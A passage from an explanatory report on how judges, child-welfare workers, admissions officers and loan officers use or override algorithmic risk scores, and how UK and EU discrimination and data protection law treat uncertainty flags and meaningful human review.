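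This seems to favour adding friction only for the less skilled judges, but a court would struggle to identify them. Experience, politics and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group, but that is a poor basis for restricting an individual judge. Past performance is a better guide. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point further above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was typically 0.69 points further above it in the second half. Even so, Angelova and colleagues consider most of the estimates too imprecise to rate individual judges.

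### Loan officers and the applicants they refuse

This study covered only bail judges, although later work has cited it as evidence about lenders. It therefore gives only indirect support to Sargeant and colleagues' expectation that lenders will seldom use overrides to help applicants with sparse files. Angelova and colleagues cite a closer commercial parallel, a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires overall. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment also lost accuracy by disagreeing with their AI, but they were reviewing past applications rather than deciding current ones.

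A bank that studies its own officers has the same missing-outcomes problem as the court. Its records will contain cases where officers were too lenient but none where they were too strict, so managers could end up discouraging the wrong kind of override.

Suppose officers refuse 100 applicants whom the tool labelled "low risk". If a default costs the bank three times as much as refusing a good borrower, these refusals saved money only if more than 25 of the applicants would have defaulted. The low default rate among the "low risk" applicants who got loans doesn't show how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, because the officers may have had good reasons for refusing them.

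The bank could find out by lending to 40 of the 100, chosen at random. If only four defaulted, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 25% and that the overrides were losing money. It could more cheaply follow the refused applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for rejected mortgage applicants, although someone who keeps up with a credit card might still have defaulted on a larger loan. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random and some officers approve nearly everyone, it could also use Angelova and colleagues' method.

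### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call-screening workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score for each child. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a simulated rule that investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 20 percentage points under the rule and nine under the workers' decisions.

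The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The new figures are slightly smaller.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
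| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap under the tool alone depends partly on the cut-off, but it would still have been 11.7 points if the agency had used a stricter cut-off and investigated only the children in the tool's highest category.

In the first row, workers decided in almost the same way with the tool as they had without it, so the figures don't show that they examined each score and corrected the biased ones. They may instead have given the scores little weight. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show which happened, because other things may have changed when the tool arrived.

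One worker's account suggests how people might have narrowed the gap without trying to. According to GroupLens' blog post on the study (2022), the worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and thought a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant. Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, gave extra weight to criminal records that the score already included.

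It is unclear whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. With the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from this comparison. The decision to investigate also affects the outcome used to judge it, because an investigation can lead the agency to place a child in foster care. Unlike a jailed defendant, a child whom the agency doesn't investigate may still come to its attention later, but the records are still a biased measure of which children were in danger.

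*Better Together?* (2025) reports that, in a separate field experiment, giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced the unwarranted racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. A tool with a large racial gap of its own can still correct some of the mistakes people make without it.

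In Allegheny County, some overrides required a supervisor's approval, which is a form of friction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a period when a technical fault made the county's tool display wrong scores for some children. Workers were not warned which scores were wrong, but they followed the tool less often in those cases, even when they needed approval to override it.

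They may have succeeded because the fault affected the score but not the rest of the evidence. A worker who read an alarming report beside a low score had reason to doubt the score. Errors are harder to spot when the tool is working properly, because misleading information in a file can distort both the score and the worker's judgment. It is also unclear from the study how the approval rule affected overrides. Workers overrode wrong scores despite the rule, but without it they might have overridden more scores, both wrong and correct.

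### Admissions officers shown one of two scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice between two equally defensible models affects real decisions. During the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. For each applicant, they chose at random which model's score to display. The officers didn't know which model a score came from, saw no warning or measure of uncertainty, and faced no extra step if they disagreed with the score.

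The models gave 14,305 applicants, or 73%, two different scores. Of these, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower score. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

Lee and colleagues rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point, but a one-point increase would still raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. The results are therefore compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter to a rejected applicant. On average, showing the higher score also didn't help applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who were more likely than others to be admitted.

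The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A simpler reason to expect a small effect is that the researchers trained both models to predict the university's own past decisions, so officers mostly learned from the score what people like them would probably decide anyway.

This design avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it measures only whether the score changed the decision, and every applicant has a decision, including those the university rejected. But the study can't show whether the officers were right to disregard the score.

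### What differed between the settings

The four main settings differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them.

| Setting | Information beyond the tool | Recommended default | What an override required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | The officer's account by phone | No money bail at low or moderate risk | A few spoken words |
| City bail | Description of charges, officer's notes | Release or detain | Nothing |
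| Child-welfare screening | The caller's report | Investigate children in the highest category | A supervisor's approval in some cases |
| College admissions | Recommendation letters, counselors' reports | None | Nothing |

Extra information seems to help only people who know which parts of it matter. The city's judges all read the same kind of report, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm. Lee and colleagues cite a more encouraging trial at Georgia State University, where in about two-thirds of their interventions student advisers appeared to use knowledge that the algorithm lacked. Advisers can ask a student what has gone wrong, whereas the city's bail judges rarely asked the defendant anything and generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

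The displayed score had little effect on the admissions officers even though they were also short of time, which might be expected to make people follow a tool more closely. Applications had risen while many applicants had stopped submitting test scores. None of these studies varied the workload, so they can't show how much it matters.

Fear of blame differs between settings, but it can't explain every pattern of overrides. Judges have more to fear from a crime by someone they released than from a needless detention, while admissions officers have little to fear from a single bad choice. Child-welfare workers could expect blame for leaving a child in danger, which should push them towards investigating, but they investigated fewer children than the tool rated high-risk.

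Some overrides also serve aims that the tool doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores in Virginia felony sentencing lengthened sentences for defendants with high scores and shortened them for those with low scores. But as Lee and colleagues note, judges in that study were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges consider them less to blame. Counting this leniency as a prediction error would treat a disagreement about punishment as a mistake about risk. This objection is weaker for bail decisions in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct.

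The clearest evidence is about the default, because Kentucky added a recommendation to risk levels that judges could already use. The effect of that recommendation suggests that a bank should think carefully about what action its label implies. For flagged applicants, the bank could drop the recommendation, much as McLaughlin and Spiess propose for borderline cases, and ask officers for a reason whichever way they decide, so that neither choice is easier.

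## Discrimination and data protection law on flags and human review

A bank that withholds its recommendation for flagged applicants and asks officers for reasons may change both its decisions and its legal position. In the United Kingdom, discrimination law restricts rules that look neutral but hurt one group more than another. Data protection law gives people extra rights when no human has played a meaningful part in a decision about them. Sargeant and colleagues applied both laws to uncertainty thresholds and concluded that flagging uncertain predictions is legally preferable to withholding them. They believe theirs is the first such analysis under UK law, and no court appears to have ruled on such a threshold.

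### How a neutral threshold can discriminate

Under the *Equality Act 2010*, a lender discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. Good motives are no defence, apart from narrow exceptions. An entropy threshold probably isn't direct discrimination, because British courts have generally required a criterion to correspond exactly to the characteristic, as pregnancy does to sex. Entropy also depends on other things, such as data quality and how well the model fits.

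Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. Section 19 of the Act sets out the test, which has three main steps:

1. The organisation applies the same "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone.
2. This rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with people who don't, and the claimant suffers that disadvantage.
3. The organisation can't show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

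To be proportionate, the rule must be rationally connected to the aim and reasonably necessary to achieve it. Necessity depends partly on whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same aim.

Since the Act changed in January 2024, people who lack the protected characteristic but suffer the same disadvantage can also claim, as Foot Anstey's *Indirect discrimination* explains. If a bank's threshold catches many applicants of one nationality because their credit histories are abroad, a British applicant returning from ten years overseas might also be able to challenge it.

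### Withholding under the three steps

Suppose the bank withholds every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, which hides 10% of predictions in one group and 25% in another. The threshold applies to everyone, so the first step is easy to meet. For the second step, Sargeant and colleagues argue that the procedure itself is the disadvantage. Applicants in the second group more often wait for a manual review and depend on whichever officer opens the file. The claim is stronger if the difference in rates comes from poor calibration, which the bank could have corrected.

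This argument is more convincing about the wait than about the missing prediction. An applicant whom the model would have labelled "high risk" may be better off if the officer never sees the label. In criminal justice, Sargeant and colleagues themselves treat the unaided human decision as the baseline against which an institution must justify using a tool, so it is harder to call such a decision a disadvantage there.

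At the third step, the bank could say it wants to prevent wrongful refusals caused by uncertain predictions. Withholding serves this aim only if officers wrongly refuse fewer applicants without the prediction, and the experiments on withholding gave mixed results. The bank would also have to explain why it rejected three alternatives that Sargeant and colleagues list: recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group, and flagging. None of these discards the prediction or diverts applicants into a separate process. The bank could reply that these alternatives would be too slow or less effective, but it would need evidence.

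Separate thresholds are riskier than their place on that list suggests. If the bank withholds the prediction for one applicant at 35% risk but not for another who differs only in race, the disadvantaged applicant could allege direct discrimination, which the bank could not legally justify. Recalibrating by race could raise the same problem. Improving the model's estimates for everyone with a thin or foreign credit file would be safer.

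### Flags under the same steps

A threshold for flags is also a rule that applies to everyone, but Sargeant and colleagues see a difference between flagging and withholding at the second step. A flagged applicant goes through the same AI-assisted process as everyone else, except that the officer has more information. Any disadvantage comes from how officers react to the flag, so a claimant would need evidence from the particular bank. If the claim reached the third step, the bank could argue that flagging is less restrictive than withholding because the officer still sees the prediction.

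The first part of this argument holds only if the flag is just a mark on the screen. If it triggers a second review or a compulsory wait, flagged applicants are again handled separately and more slowly. But a mark alone may not interrupt an officer's habits, as the confidence message in the meal experiment suggested. A bank that adds friction to make its flags work therefore loses some of their legal advantage.

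Flags must also have a rational connection to the aim, and Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether flags improve decisions. That uncertainty also weakens the case against withholding predictions, because flags make withholding unnecessary only if they achieve the aim about as well. If a bank's officers did better when predictions were withheld, as participants did in the wildlife experiment, the bank could argue that flags would not achieve the aim as well.

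Biased overrides are a greater threat to the justification. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, flags prevent 60 wrongful refusals and cause 20 in a large group, but prevent five and cause 25 in a smaller one. The bank makes 20 fewer wrongful refusals overall, which serves its aim, but the smaller group suffers 20 more. Sargeant and colleagues accept that flags could fail the proportionality test if they systematically triggered biased overrides. The bank would then have to consider making warnings more informative, training its officers or requiring them to give reasons for overrides.

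If the bank wants to prevent wrongful refusals, a simpler alternative is to flag only uncertain "high risk" labels. Flagging a "low risk" label can hardly prevent a refusal and can cause one. To defend flagging both labels, the bank would need a second aim, such as avoiding defaults, and evidence that its officers can tell which flagged "low risk" applicants will default.

### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

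People usually bring discrimination claims after they have suffered harm, but public bodies have to look for discrimination earlier. Section 149 of the Equality Act, the public sector equality duty, requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

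South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of people in public places with a watchlist. If the software found a match, someone, usually a police officer, reviewed the images before deciding whether to intervene, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges in facial recognition*. The cameras had twice scanned Edward Bridges, who was not on the watchlist, once at a protest. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019. According to the Law Gazette, the Court of Appeal then held that the force had breached the equality duty both before and while using the technology.

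The force breached its duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, so Bridges did not have to prove that it was. In a presentation titled *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the human rights group Liberty, notes that the force had no access to the manufacturer's information and had not tested the software properly. She concludes that a public body can't meet the duty by pointing to a lack of evidence. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, by contrast, let judges use a secret formula as long as they received a caution about it.

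Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat *Bridges* as a decision about who must test a government algorithm, the state or the person it affects. The ruling makes the state responsible for much of that testing. A police force that buys a reoffending tool should therefore ask the supplier how well calibrated the tool is within each group, and Sargeant and colleagues think a force that doesn't ask is unlikely to meet the duty. The force should also keep checking the tool once it is in use. If the tool flags uncertain predictions, these checks would sensibly include whose predictions officers override. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

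Public law may also require officials to make reasonable inquiries before deciding individual cases. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister had ordered a council to replace its grammar schools without finding out whether the council could select grammar school pupils if teachers refused to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not informed himself adequately. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when an AI system materially influences officials' decisions, they should likewise inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The standard is low, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. But a flag warns the official that a particular prediction is doubtful, which would make it harder to defend signing the decision without looking further.

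### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Until February 2026, UK data protection law prohibited solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now allows most of these decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

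These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so a flag could help a bank avoid them. An officer who sees a prediction and a yellow flag, then clicks "agree", has on paper received a warning and exercised judgement. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses the four safeguards even if the officer clicks "agree" on every file. Sargeant and colleagues warn that a flag could then become a compliance device. EPIC described the same loophole to the UK regulator, in which a human presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. Before Parliament passed the Act, delli Santi's briefing for the Open Rights Group, *The Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), proposed extending the protections to partly automated decisions, which would have largely closed the loophole.

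The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a stricter view of what counts as human review. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. They should do this for every decision, not just in spot checks. Showing an officer a flag would not be enough on its own to meet these criteria.

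The draft also creates a problem for selective friction, which is meant to focus attention on a few cases. Suppose an officer has 60 applications, studies the 12 flagged ones and approves or refuses the other 48 as the model recommends. Only the 12 decisions have meaningful human involvement, so the bank owes the other 48 applicants the safeguards. Sargeant and colleagues raise this objection to withholding, because officers may accept the predictions they can see without scrutiny, but it applies equally to flags. In the uncertain cases, withholding is easier to defend than flagging, because an officer can't rubber-stamp a prediction they can't see.

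The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports a similar split among employers. Most employers the ICO engaged with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making some of them. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a person made each one.

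The Act lets the government define meaningful human involvement by regulation, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Separate regulations from 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the finished code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

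Data protection law and discrimination law create conflicting incentives for human review. A bank can avoid the automated-decision safeguards by adding a human reviewer, but if that reviewer's overrides fall more heavily on one group, the bank faces a greater risk of liability under the Equality Act.

### The European Union

The EU has kept the older approach. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines as those taken by technical means without meaningful human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*,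 October 2026). Uber has appealed.

Adding a loan officer is a less reliable way to avoid the rules on automated decisions in the EU. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Flagging uncertain scores might help a lender show that its officers treat those scores with care, but it wouldn't show how they treat unflagged ones.

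The EU's AI Act deals with human review more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. An uncertainty display or flag could help with all of this. But general warnings are also meant to create awareness, and the *Loomis* cautions did not change participants' bail decisions.

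*Better Together?* identifies other weaknesses in the Act, including how it divides responsibility for oversight between developers and the organisations that use their systems. It also criticises the lack of rules on how those organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

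The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that a human reviewer makes a decision less automated. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a tool for predicting reoffending in Durham, England, where police officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation" where reviewers rely heavily on a system, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

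The paper offers no legal interpretation, so this presumption is not binding. If regulators adopted it, a bank could no longer rely on an officer's presence alone and would have to show what the officer contributed. The EDPS also recommends confidence scores to help reviewers judge how reliable an output is. It warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person.

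### Records that would test a design

A bank needs records to show that its reviewers do more than click. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a human was involved in each decision. Sargeant and colleagues propose logging the prediction's entropy, whether that entropy caused the prediction to be flagged or withheld, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. A court or regulator would need somewhat more than this to test the design fully.

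| Record | What it would help to check |
|---|---|
| Probability, entropy, threshold and version of the model | Calibration and flag rates in each group |
| What the officer saw on the screen | Whether the flag appeared, and whether the prediction was hidden |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether the officer examined the case |
| Decision and reasons, for agreement as well as overrides | Whether the officer weighed evidence or repeated a stock phrase |
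| Protected characteristics, stored apart from the officer's file | Whether overrides fall more heavily on one group |
| Later repayment or default | Whether overrides were right, for applicants who got loans |

The rate of agreement is the easiest figure to extract from such a log, but it is a poor test of meaningful involvement. An officer who studies every file and finds nothing the model has missed may be right to agree each time. If regulators treated high agreement as proof of rubber-stamping, officers could satisfy them by overriding a few predictions at random, which would make decisions worse. Agreement is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when an officer accepts every flagged prediction within five seconds without opening a document.

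Sargeant and colleagues think the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping is to require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model, though they want more research on which kinds of documentation improve decisions. Kentucky's judges used stock phrases, which suggests that letting reviewers word their own reasons isn't enough. A bank could instead ask officers to name the document or fact that decided the case and say whether the model had already used it. An auditor could then check a sample of answers against the files. This would also expose officers who count a missed payment that the model had already counted.

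If officers refuse more flagged "low risk" applicants from one group than from another, even a complete log can't show whether the flag caused the difference. Finding out would take a trial like the one proposed earlier, in which the flag is randomly left off some uncertain predictions.
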